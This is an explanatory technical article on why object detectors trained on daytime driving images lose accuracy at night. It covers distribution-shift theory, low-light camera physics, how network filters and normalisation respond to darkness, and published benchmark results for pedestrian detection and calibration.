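# Night-time failure of vision systems trained on daytime images: causes, certification and liability

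## What is distribution shift in a vision system?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Nightfall is a familiar cause in computer vision. A model that learned to recognise people from daytime photographs can work well by day but badly at night, even with no broken part or programming error. Every copy of the product has the same weakness because it runs the same model.

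For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA, the American motoring association, drove a 2024 Honda Accord at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace. The car had pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), which detects pedestrians and brakes if the driver does not. In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy in all five runs. At night, on low beams and with no street lighting, it avoided the dummy in two runs, slowed before hitting it in one, and hit it at full speed without warning or braking in two. This is what distribution shift would look like from outside the car, but AAA did not examine how Honda had trained the system, so the test cannot show that a shortage of night images caused the failures. Such systems often combine a camera with radar, and a camera receives less light in the dark however well the system is trained.

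### Training and scoring a detector

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image, names the objects and gives each box a confidence score from 0 to 1. It learns from images labelled by hand. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes this labelling for the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving scenes from the self-driving company Waymo. Trained labellers drew a tight rectangle around every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist visible in the camera images, around 12 million objects in all.

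Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its boxes match the human ones as closely as possible. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, writes the procedure as

$$\theta_0 = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{k} L(x_k, y_k, \theta)$$

where $x_k$ is a training image, $y_k$ its labelled boxes, $\theta$ the parameters and $L$ the loss, a penalty for wrong, missing or badly placed boxes. The sum runs over the training images and nothing else. If 95 in every 100 of them show daylight, an adjustment that helps a little by day and hurts at night can still lower the total, and training will keep it.

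Engineers test the finished detector on labelled images held back from training. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of equal size must therefore share at least two thirds of their area. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call "recall", is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If the test images contain 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, its precision is 89% and its detection rate is 80%.

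Both figures depend on a confidence threshold below which the system discards a box. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed people. The score mAP50 takes in all thresholds at once. For each class of object it uses the area under the curve of precision against detection rate,

$$AP = \int_0^1 \max\{p(r') : r' \ge r\}\,dr$$

where $p(r)$ is the precision at detection rate $r$, and it then averages over the classes. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the "50" stands for the 50% overlap rule.

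Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained a recent detector, YOLO11m, on clear daytime images and tested it on more of the same. Its mAP50 for pedestrians was 0.64, but that is not the share of pedestrians it found, which was only 55%. Its precision was 75%. The detection rate is far below the Accord's five out of five, but the tasks differ. AAA's dummy crossed an open track directly ahead, while the test images came from BDD100K, a large public set of dashcam videos. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, report that roughly half the labelled objects in the set are partly hidden. A detector that finds nearly every pedestrian at noon probably faces an easier task than this.

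### What training promises

Testing a detector on held-back images is like polling a sample of voters. If the images are independent random draws from the distribution that the detector will face, its error on them will be close to its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the model is fixed before the test, the measured error rate on $m$ images differs from the true one by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. With 10,000 images, the gap stays within about 1.4 percentage points 95% of the time. A bound based on the training images needs an extra allowance for how flexible the model is, because the model was fitted to those images.

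This reasoning assumes one fixed distribution. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality fails when the sample comes from one setting and the system is used in another, and the standard guarantee fails with it. Another 10,000 noon images would narrow the margin around the noon error but leave the midnight error as uncertain as before. The theory gives no figure for the midnight error, so it does not predict that the system will fail at night.

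### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for the right answer, the true boxes and names. Xu's definitions, with day as the training setting and night as the setting of use, are these:

- **Covariate shift:** $P_{day}(x) \ne P_{night}(x)$ but $P_{day}(y|x) = P_{night}(y|x)$. The inputs change, while the right answer for any given input does not. A man in a dark coat at the edge of a headlight beam makes an image that is rare in the training set, and the right answer is still "pedestrian".
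- **Label shift:** $P_{day}(y) \ne P_{night}(y)$ but $P_{day}(x|y) = P_{night}(x|y)$. The mix of objects changes, while each kind of object looks as it did. Fewer lorries and more taxis would be an example, if they looked the same at both hours.
- **Concept shift:** $P_{day}(y|x) \ne P_{night}(y|x)$ but $P_{day}(x) = P_{night}(x)$. The same image now has a different right answer, for instance because one team of labellers calls a person pushing a bicycle a pedestrian and another team calls that person a cyclist.

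Xu treats the change from day to night as covariate shift, which seems right as a first description. But real comparisons can change the mix of objects as well as the light. Mahin and colleagues trained on daytime images with about eight labelled cars for every labelled person, then tested on night images from another dataset, ACDC, with about 2.4 cars per person.

Darkness also makes it less safe to assume that the correct label for a given image stays the same. A nearly black picture may not contain enough information to show whether anyone is there. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, describes how the labellers of Dark Zurich, a night dataset, improved their labels by comparing each night image with a daytime picture of the same place. A detector on a dark road has only the night image. Some night-time failures therefore come from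 lost information, which changing the mix of training images would not restore.

### The Ben-David bound

What can anyone guarantee about night from daytime labels? The standard answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any model $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ of models that training could have produced,

$$\varepsilon_{night}(h) \le \varepsilon_{day}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_{day}, D_{night}) + \lambda$$

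A vision model's error on night-time images is at most the sum of its error on daytime images, a distance between the daytime and night-time image distributions, and the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve on both.

A manufacturer can measure the daytime error $\varepsilon_{day}(h)$ with labelled daytime images. The distance $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on daytime images and how often they disagree on night images. This gap matters because two models can agree on almost every daytime image but disagree at night, and daytime labels give no way to choose between them. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the day and night errors of $h^*$, the model for which that sum is lowest.

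The trained model's night error is at most the night error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree at night. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most their daytime disagreement rate plus half the distance. The models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their daytime disagreement rate is at most the sum of their daytime errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

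Estimating the distance requires night images but no night labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate distances of this kind by marking every day image 0 and every night image 1, then training a classifier to separate them; the better it does, the larger the distance. Day and night photographs are very easy to tell apart, so for a flexible class of models half the distance will be close to 1, its maximum. The bound then guarantees only that the night error will not exceed roughly 100%, so it should not be used to predict the actual error.

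*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) also objects that the theorem covers only yes-or-no classification, whereas a detector also has to place boxes, and that the largest gap over all pairs of models is hard to compute in practice. The theorem still provides a list of the quantities that have to be small before daytime results can be used to predict performance at night.

The term $\lambda$ is large when no single model does well on both distributions, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that bringing the distributions closer together may not be enough in that case. For day and night, a model that does well on both seems to exist. Yu and colleagues trained one detector on 30,000 images drawn at random from all hours. On average precision out of 100, a stricter score than mAP50, it reached 29.5 on daytime images and 26.0 on the rest. A detector trained only on daytime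 images reached 30.6 on daytime images but 23.6 on the rest, and one trained only on the rest reached 25.3 there. The mixed detector thus did about as well on each set of images as the detector trained only on that set. These scores are not the error rates in the theorem, but they suggest that the problem comes mostly from the distance term, and so from the choice of training images.

### Why driving datasets lean towards daylight

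Most well-known public driving datasets contain few night scenes. According to *Survey and Systematization of 3D Object Detection Models and Methods* (2022), KITTI, a pioneering German dataset from 2012, was recorded entirely in daytime and mostly in sunshine. Sun and colleagues count 806 day, 102 night and 92 dawn scenes in the training and validation sets of the Waymo Open Dataset. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) report that 11.6% of *nuScenes*, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, was recorded at night. BDD100K, however, has about as many night videos as day videos, and *DrivIng* (2026) covers one 18 km route by day, at dusk and at night in nearly equal parts.

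| Dataset | Unit counted | Night share |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | all recordings | 0% |
| Waymo Open | 1,000 scenes | 10.2% |
| nuScenes | about 40,000 labelled frames | 11.6% |
| *DrivIng* | about 63,000 labelled frames | 31.3% |
| BDD100K | 100,000 videos | about equal to day |

Cost is one reason vision systems are trained on daytime images. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* reports that labelling night images is expensive and difficult. *NPSim* (2025) reports that labelled night images are hard to obtain, and so proposes a method for turning daytime images into simulated night ones.

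How a team gathers its footage probably matters as much. Caesar and colleagues planned their drives and picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes by hand, favouring dense traffic, construction sites and unusual manoeuvres. They also chose some scenes for variety of light, but searching for busy streets tends to turn up daytime scenes. Yu and colleagues used videos uploaded by tens of thousands of ordinary drivers and ended up with about as much night footage as daytime footage. Carmakers also train on private footage, and the public counts do not show its mix of day and night.

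### Averaging over day and night

A test set made up mostly of daytime images also makes a night-time weakness hard to see in the overall score. For example, a hypothetical detector tested on 9,500 daytime and 500 night-time pedestrians might find 98% of the first group (9,310 people) and 70% of the second (350). Its overall detection rate would be 96.6%. If it found nobody at night, it would still score 93.1%.

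Real test sets can be nearly as lopsided. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) cuts BDD100K down to 1,000 day and 100 night images to study an under-represented condition. At that ratio, if day and night images contained the same number of objects on average, a 30-point fall in the night-time detection rate would lower the overall rate by less than three points.

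The same detector's results can also be weighted by the light conditions in which pedestrians die. Of the 7,314 pedestrians killed in the US in 2023, 77% died in the dark, 19% in daylight and 2% each at dawn and dusk, according to *Pedestrians* (2025), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. (The share killed in the dark in 2024 was 76%, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026).) If night has a weight of 77% and everything else counts as day, the figure becomes 0.77 × 70% + 0.23 × 98% = 76.4%.

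This calculation weights by deaths rather than by encounters. A car probably passes far more pedestrians by day than by night, and an encounter in the dark is more likely to be fatal for reasons unrelated to detectors. In ordinary driving, the hypothetical detector would find well over 76.4% of the people it passed. The 76.4% figure is more relevant to preventing deaths, but it assumes that the 70% would hold in the circumstances in which people are killed.

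The choice of weighting depends on the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, light, weather) the maker designed it for. The score for a shuttle that runs only in daylight can leave out night. A car sold for use at any hour needs a separate figure for the dark, which is 70% for the invented detector.

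## Why does a daytime-trained model misread night images?

At night a camera collects too little light to record some of the scene, and a model trained on daytime images misinterprets part of what the camera does record.

### From daylight to an unlit road

Illuminance is the amount of light falling on a surface, measured in lux. Direct sunlight gives roughly 100,000 lux, a lit street usually has 5 to 30, and an unlit road under a full moon has about 0.2. The US rule on automatic braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires at least 2,000 lux for daylight tests and at most 0.2 lux for tests in the dark, not counting the car's own lamps. The two limits differ by a factor of 10,000.

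A camera pixel measures light by turning photons into electrons. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average will vary by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. This is shot noise. *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) adds read noise, which comes from the camera's electronics and has the same size however dark the scene is. Independent errors add as squares, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

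$$SNR = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}}$$

where $r$ is the read noise in electrons. The table works this out for a read noise of 5. Its last column takes two neighbouring pixels, one of which receives 20% less light than the other, and divides the difference between them by the noise in that difference.

| Electrons collected | Signal-to-noise ratio | 20% contrast relative to its noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 100 | 15 |
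| 100 | about 9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | about 1.7 | 0.24 |

The last column matters more to a detector, which has to separate a coat from the road behind it. At 10 electrons the contrast is only 0.24 times the noise, so comparing one pixel of coat with one of road gives almost no clue to which is darker. Averaging over 100 pixels of each raises the ratio to 2.4. A pedestrian close to the car covers thousands of pixels and may still stand out, while a distant one covers far fewer.

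### Why a longer exposure does not solve it

A longer exposure collects more photons, but a video camera must finish each exposure before the next frame starts. This limits exposure to 33.3 ms at 30 frames per second and 16.6 ms at 60, according to *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021).

A car at 40 km/h moves about 0.37 m during a 33 ms exposure. An object straight ahead hardly shifts in the image in that time. But if the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the image of a pedestrian 15 m ahead and 3 m to the side shifts by about 5 pixels, which is about half the width of a leg at that distance. Collecting 100 electrons instead of 10 would take ten times the exposure, during which the car would travel 3.7 m.

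Sundar, Thodima and colleagues (2026), in *Quanta Perception as Probabilistic Events*, tested this trade-off with a single-photon sensor in scenes lit by less than 0.05 lux. When they summed the photons into ordinary frames, the frames were useless for vision tasks, even with noise and blur carefully balanced. They then adapted each pixel's exposure to motion, making it long for still background and short where something moved. With these exposures, an off-the-shelf model could track a running person's pose without retraining. The demonstration did not measure accuracy, but it suggests that the fault lay largely in the ordinary frames rather than in the model.

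Gain, the other setting a camera can raise, multiplies the signal and its noise together after the pixel has collected them, so the picture gets brighter but no more informative. Cui, Li and colleagues note in *Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection* that higher sensitivity also adds electronic noise. In car cameras, noise can dominate a low-light image, according to Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto (2020) in *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications*.

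Cameras lose some detail even after the sensor has recorded it, because they usually reduce their output to 8 bits, or 256 brightness levels per colour. For *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023), Chen, Fu and colleagues photographed 2,230 scenes twice from a tripod, once with a normal exposure and once with an exposure 10 to 100 times shorter. A network trained on the dark versions to outline objects reached an average precision of 39.0 out of 100 with the sensor's full 14 bits, 38.6 with 10 bits and 35.5 with 8.

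### Headlamps, glare and lost colour

On an unlit road, most of the useful light comes from the car itself. NHTSA describes headlamps as a compromise between seeing far ahead and not dazzling other drivers, which is why cars have both high and low beams. A normal high beam reaches about 150 m, according to the lighting trade publication Driving Vision News. A low beam points slightly downwards and has a sharp upper edge called the cut-off.

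If a low-beam headlamp is 65 cm above the road and its cut-off drops by 1 cm per metre, the cut-off is 35 cm above the ground at 30 m. A pedestrian's shins get the beam's full light at that distance, and the rest of the body gets only weaker stray light. Real low beams throw more light upwards on the kerb side, so a pedestrian there is better lit than one stepping out from the other side. Driving Vision News' *AEB* (2026) calls detecting pedestrians by low beam alone "still a pain in the neck".

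Distance quickly makes this worse. The light a lamp casts on a person falls with the square of the distance, and so does the number of pixels the person covers. The total light the camera receives from the person therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves one sixteenth of the light.

Street lamps and other vehicles' headlights cause the opposite problem. *2PCNet* (2023) lists their glare and glow among the features of night images, and Cui and colleagues add lens flare, the streaks and haze that a bright light produces in a scratched or imperfect lens. A camera can also cover only a limited range of brightness in one exposure. If a pixel holds at most 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 5 electrons, its range is 2,000 to 1, and the difference in brightness between an oncoming headlamp and a pedestrian's dark coat beside it is far greater. Exposing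 for the coat turns the headlamp into a white blotch, and exposing for the headlamp turns the coat black. Some cameras merge a long and a short exposure to capture both, but a moving pedestrian is in a slightly different place in each.

Cameras also record colour less accurately at night. Most colour cameras put a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, so each pixel gets only part of the light. The camera works out colours by comparing neighbouring pixels, and in low light, noise in those pixels shows up as false colour. Under old sodium street lamps, which give almost purely yellow light, a red jacket and a green one look much the same.

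Reflective clothing makes a pedestrian easy for a human driver to spot at night because it sends headlamp light back towards the car, but a daytime-trained model can still miss the person wearing it. By day, a reflective vest looks like a solid yellow torso with a head above and legs below. At night, the strips shine bright white while the rest of the body stays dark, so the image shows a few disconnected bars instead of a human outline. Daytime training images contain nothing like this, and in track tests, production cars have failed to brake for a dummy wearing such strips.

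### Inside the network

Many detectors are convolutional networks. Their basic part is a filter, a small grid of numbers that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values by those numbers, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. Filters in the early layers respond to edges, which later layers combine into textures, then limbs, then people.

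Training on daytime images sets the constants in a model's filters to suit daytime contrast. Suppose a filter subtracts the left pixel from the right pixel, then subtracts 10 to exclude minor irregularities, and outputs zero if the result is negative. A daytime edge with a contrast of 50 produces an output of 40. With a tenth of the light, the same edge has a contrast of 5, so the filter outputs zero and the next layer receives no trace of the edge, even though it is still in the image.

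*Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation* (Du, Shi and Deng, 2023) uses an older theory of vision in which an image is $I = R \cdot L$, where $R$ is how much light each surface reflects and $L$ is how much falls on it. If $L$ drops to a tenth across a whole object, the differences between neighbouring pixels shrink tenfold but their ratios stay the same. A network that relied on these ratios would be far less sensitive to nightfall, but training on daytime images does little to make a network rely on them.

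Normalisation can add to the damage. Many networks rescale their internal signals with

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is a filter's output, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of that output over the training images. In normal use both stay fixed after training. If $\mu$ is 10 and $\sigma$ is 4, a limb that gives 18 by day comes out at +2. If darkness cuts the 18 to 1.8, the result is about −2, and the next step may set it to zero.

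Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) measured such changes in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*. They trained ResNet-18, a common network, on computer-rendered images of ten kinds of object under normal lighting, then dimmed the light in the test images. The average activations shifted in every layer, and accuracy fell quickly as the lighting moved away from the training conditions. Only the lighting changed, so camera noise was probably not the cause. A new first layer that divides each edge by the local brightness reduced the shift and kept accuracy steadier. Rescaling the brightness of the input image did not help on real night photographs.

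Correcting outdated normalisation statistics recovers only a small part of the performance lost at night, so most of the loss must come from the filters or from the images themselves. Lengyel and colleagues tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, scored by how well its regions overlap the true ones. Recomputing the statistics from the night images raised its score from 34.1 to 36.3 out of 100. *Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) used layers that adapt to each image, which raised the night score from 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.75 for the unmodified network by day.

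To study the effect of noise, Chen and colleagues compared the internal maps that a network computed from a normal and a dark photograph of the same scene. In the dark version, early maps were full of speckle and deep maps responded more weakly to objects, and they attribute the missed objects to this. ResNets shrink their maps by keeping one value in four, which does not average out noise. Replacing this step with a learned weighted average reduced the disturbance (the squared distance between the two sets of maps) from 1.53 to 1.37 and raised average precision in the dark from 38.0 to 39.3. But the change also added 1.1 points on well-lit photographs, so the improvement is weak evidence that noise in the maps caused the misses.

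Other work has found similar changes in real photographs. *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset* (2018) reports that the same object yields clearly different features in bright and low light. In *FRBNet* (2025), a standard detector's responses to dark images were less concentrated on contours, such as a bicycle frame or a head, than those of a network built for low light. *LightQANet* (2025) studied an image-enhancement network that represents images with 1,024 learned codes. On dark images, the network used a few codes far too often and others too little. The network's design seems to make some difference. In *Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection* (2024), low light reduced the accuracy of convolutional classifiers by about 10 points and that of transformers, a newer design, by about 6.

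At the last step, weak activations cause a detector to miss pedestrians. A detector commonly converts its final activation $z$ for each candidate box into a confidence score with $1/(1+e^{-z})$. An activation of 2 gives 0.88, and one of −1 gives 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the system discards the box that scored 0.27, and its output is the same as if that stretch of road were empty. Detectors also make the opposite error. In *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras in Variable Ambient Lighting* (2018), a detector mistook street lamps for headlights and reported cars that were not there.

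### Unlearned and missing information

When a detector misses someone at night, the image may contain enough evidence of the person but the model has not learned to use it, or the evidence may never have reached the sensor. More training can fix only the first problem.

A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this exact. Let $Y$ be what is really in the scene, $X$ the recorded image and $Z$ anything a computer works out from $X$ alone. Then

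$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is how much one quantity reveals about another. No model or enhancement filter can get more about the scene out of an image than the image holds.

Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026), in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, measured that loss on small pictures of clothing. The information each picture carried about its label fell rapidly once the sensor detected fewer than 10,000 to 100,000 photons. The pictures have 784 pixels, so the decline begins at roughly 13 to 130 photons per pixel, close to the lower two rows of the table above. At 1,000 photons in total, a person could hardly tell a pullover from a shirt. The calculation left out read noise, so a real camera would do worse. But a pullover and a shirt are much more alike than a pedestrian and an empty road, so the exact numbers will not carry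 over.

The paired photographs of Chen and colleagues give an idea of how the two causes divide, because the scenes are identical in both lights.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light | Normal light | 48.1 |
| Normal light | Dark | 31.6 |
| Dark | Dark | 39.0 |

The network scores 16.5 points lower in the dark. Training on dark images recovers 7.4 of those points and leaves a gap of 9.1. The 7.4 overstates the loss from not having trained on dark images, and the 9.1 overstates the loss from information missing in them. The network trained in normal light had learned from processed pictures, while the dark test used raw sensor data, and correcting for the file format alone recovered 2.2 points. A network that Chen and colleagues redesigned to resist noise scored 42.7 on the same dark images, compared with 39.0 for the original design trained on dark images.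 The test also excluded motion blur, because the camera was on a tripod, and people were not among its eight kinds of object.

A lack of training on night images may explain only part of a daytime-trained model's errors on night street scenes. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) tested a network that labels every pixel. It scored 25.0 on ACDC's night images when trained on clear daytime images from another dataset, and 59.2 when trained on ACDC's own night images, a rise of 34 points. The same network scored 46.0 at night when trained on ACDC's rain images, which were all taken by day. About 21 of the 34 points may therefore have come from matching the camera and the country, or from practice with poor visibility in general.

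Even when the network was trained on each condition separately, night remained the hardest, with a score of 59.2 against 68.7 for fog and 73.5 for rain. The exception was recognising people, where it scored 67.4 at night, 53.5 in fog and 70.8 in rain. Street lamps probably helped, since most of the recordings come from towns.

Comparisons between datasets need the same caution. In *DLDA*, Hu, Zhao and Li report that a detector trained on ordinary photographs scored 63.4 on dark ones (mAP50, out of 100), while one fine-tuned on labelled dark photographs scored 77.8. The score rose from 39.1 to 74.0 for boats, but only from 76.9 to 78.8 for people. Darkness is very unlikely to explain why the gain was eighteen times as large for boats. Differences in how boats were photographed or labelled in the two collections are a likelier reason.

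Human labellers provide another estimate of how much information is missing from night images. Before consulting the matching daytime pictures, they marked every region they could not identify with certainty in 151 night images from Dark Zurich. Those regions made up 21% of the labelled pixels (56.7 million of 272.2 million), according to *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019). A machine might do better by picking up traces too faint for the eye, especially in raw sensor data.

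The same work found severe labelling errors, especially in dark regions, in about 70% of the 345 night images that BDD100K labels pixel by pixel. A model trained on such labels can learn to repeat labellers' wrong guesses about what was in the dark.

### Why night is not pure covariate shift

Xu treats the change from day to night as covariate shift, which requires that the same image still have the same right answer. Xu measured the statistical distance between daytime and night images and found that adding artificial night images to the training set reduced it. Because this test compares only the images, it cannot show whether that requirement is met.

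For a dark patch, it often does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patch of roadside in 100 contains a person, day or night. By day, a person produces a featureless black patch once in 1,000 times, and an empty roadside does so 5% of the time, in deep shadow for example. The chance that a black patch hides a person is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.001}{0.01 \times 0.001 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.02\%$$

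Suppose that at night, beyond the reach of the headlamps, a person appears as a black patch 40% of the time, and an empty roadside does so 60% of the time. The same calculation now gives about a 0.7% chance that a black patch is a person, so the rule "black means nobody there" is wrong 33 times as often as it was by day.

The assumption that identical inputs have identical answers does not help when the input is the whole image, even though the whole image makes it obvious that it is night. A whole night image almost never also occurs by day, so the assumption has almost no cases to apply to, and the daytime labels contain no answers for such images.

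Training on night images would teach the model the higher figure, 0.7%. But that is still far below any usable confidence threshold, so even a perfectly trained detector would not draw a box around the person in that patch.

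## How much accuracy do daytime-trained detectors lose at night?

In recent laboratory tests, detectors trained only on clear daytime images lost between 17% and 63% of their score on dry nights. The loss depends on the kind of object, the detector, and what else differs between the day and night images. When such a detector fails on a pedestrian, it usually reports nothing.

### Five detectors trained by day

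Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them without further adjustment on ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night. Three of the detectors, the small YOLOv8n and the mid-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m, belong to the YOLO family, which predicts all its bounding boxes in one pass over the image. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each one, and DETR, which is built on a transformer.

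Sakaridis and colleagues recorded the ACDC dataset by driving around Switzerland for several days, mostly in towns. Each recording contains only one adverse condition, so the night images have no rain, snow or fog. The team kept only stretches where the condition was pronounced, so detectors may lose less accuracy on an average night drive than on ACDC.

The table gives mAP50 averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. Its last column repeats the calculation with cars and people alone.

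| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Night | Night loss | Night loss, cars and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.256 | 57.5% | 33% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.316 | 52.8% | 28% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.317 | 53.6% | 27% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.278 | 50.4% | 30% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.104 | 62.9% | 39% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector. Rain cost them between 19% and 35%, and snow between 16% and 24%.

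Two rare classes, buses and trucks, account for much of the 50% to 63% loss at night. The night set contains 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and the average gives all four classes equal weight. YOLO11m lost 22% on cars and 35% on people, compared with 78% on buses and 91% on trucks. Each of the three YOLO models detected five of the 22 trucks, and detecting one more would have raised its detection rate for trucks by 4.5 percentage points. Buses and trucks may well be harder to recognise in the dark, but these samples are too small to show how much harder. Without these two classes, the loss is between 27% and 39%.

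DETR's result is also weak evidence about transformers. It scored only 0.19 on pedestrians in clear daylight, compared with 0.64 for YOLO11m. All five detectors got the same 100 passes over the training images, and DETR is known to need longer training than most.

### Missed pedestrians

For pedestrians, precision hardly changed at night, while the detection rate fell in all five detectors.

| Detector | Precision, day | Precision, night | Detection rate, day | Detection rate, night |
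|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.694 | 0.733 | 0.446 | 0.251 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.740 | 0.778 | 0.544 | 0.317 |
| YOLO11m | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.552 | 0.362 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.349 | 0.314 | 0.592 | 0.390 |
| DETR | 0.338 | 0.346 | 0.550 | 0.310 |

YOLO11m missed about 530 of the 829 pedestrians in the night images. Its precision implies that it also made about 106 false detections, or 0.22 per image. The same calculation gives 0.22 per image for the daytime test, so an engineer who checked only the detector's reports would notice no change at night.

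Lowering the confidence threshold would not restore daytime performance, because YOLO11m's mAP50 for pedestrians, which covers all thresholds, fell by 35%.

For cars, however, precision fell at night, from 0.85 to 0.69 for YOLO11m and from 0.48 to 0.18 for Faster R-CNN, so a larger share of the cars they reported were false detections. Both also found a smaller share of the real cars. Lamps and reflections that resemble headlights may have caused some of the false detections. But the night images also contain fewer cars, about four per image compared with eleven by day, which lowers precision even if the number of false detections per image stays the same.

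The 36% detection rate is for single images, so it is not the share of people a car would notice as it approached them. A car's camera takes dozens of images every second. If the chance of detection in each image were independent, a detector with this rate would miss the same person ten times in a row only about 1% of the time. But the chances are far from independent. Someone in a dark coat beyond the headlamps looks much the same in the next frame, so a detector that misses them once will probably miss them again. The true rate per encounter lies somewhere between the 36% for one image and the roughly 99% for ten independent images, and cannot be determined from still images.

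### What calibration error leaves out

Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence scores could be taken at face value. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are real. They sorted the boxes into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

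where $B_m$ is the set of boxes in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of boxes, $acc$ is the share of boxes in the bin that are correct and $conf$ is their average confidence. Lower is better.

Every term in this formula refers to boxes the detector has drawn, so a missed pedestrian, who has no box, cannot affect the result. Suppose a detector draws ten boxes, each with a confidence of 0.8, and eight are correct. Its calibration error is zero whether there are eight pedestrians on the street or eighty.

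YOLO11m's calibration error fell from 0.0214 by day to 0.0144 at night, so by this measure its confidence scores became more reliable, even though its pedestrian detection rate dropped by 19 percentage points. Calibration error also fell for the other two YOLO models. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO models' confidence is more reliable than that of the other detectors. This is fair for the boxes the models report, but it is no reason to trust them when they detect nothing on the road.

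Calibration error captures overconfident detections. At night it rose from 0.20 to 0.26 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR. But each box counts equally, so if an evaluation keeps thousands of boxes with near-zero confidence, nearly all of them false, they will pull the overall error towards zero regardless of how well the others are calibrated. A calibration figure for night use should therefore be reported with a detection rate.

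Networks that label every pixel avoid part of this problem because they give a confidence for each one, even where they have missed something. Sakaridis and colleagues tested whether low confidence picks out the regions that labellers could not identify from the night image alone. They used a score that rewards low confidence in those regions and high confidence elsewhere. DeepLabv3+, a widely used network that they had trained on night images, scored 59.1 out of 100 with its own confidence values and 59.2 when they set its confidence to 100% everywhere, so its own confidence was no use for finding those regions. It scored 67.1 when they supplied the true map of them.

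### How much of the loss comes from darkness?

BDD100K and ACDC differ in more than lighting. BDD100K consists of American dashcam videos, while ACDC consists of GoPro footage from Swiss roads. A detector might therefore do worse on ACDC even in daylight.

The fog images come from the same Swiss project and show daytime scenes, so they offer a rough check on whether the camera or the country caused most of the night-time loss. If either did, the loss should also appear in fog. On average it does not. Three of the five detectors scored higher in fog than on clear American days, and the largest loss was 3%.

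The check is less reassuring for pedestrians. Their mAP50 fell by 9% to 13% in fog and by 35% to 49% at night. YOLO11m found 55% of pedestrians on clear days, 45% in fog and 36% at night, so its drop in fog was about half its drop at night. For DETR, the drop in fog was only a tenth of the drop at night. Fog itself hides people, so the camera and the country probably explain less of the night-time drop than these fractions suggest. The fog set also contains only 238 pedestrians.

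Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera differently for the two sets, outside the windscreen at night and behind it in fog. Having no glass in the way should, if anything, give a clearer picture, so this probably did not increase the night loss.

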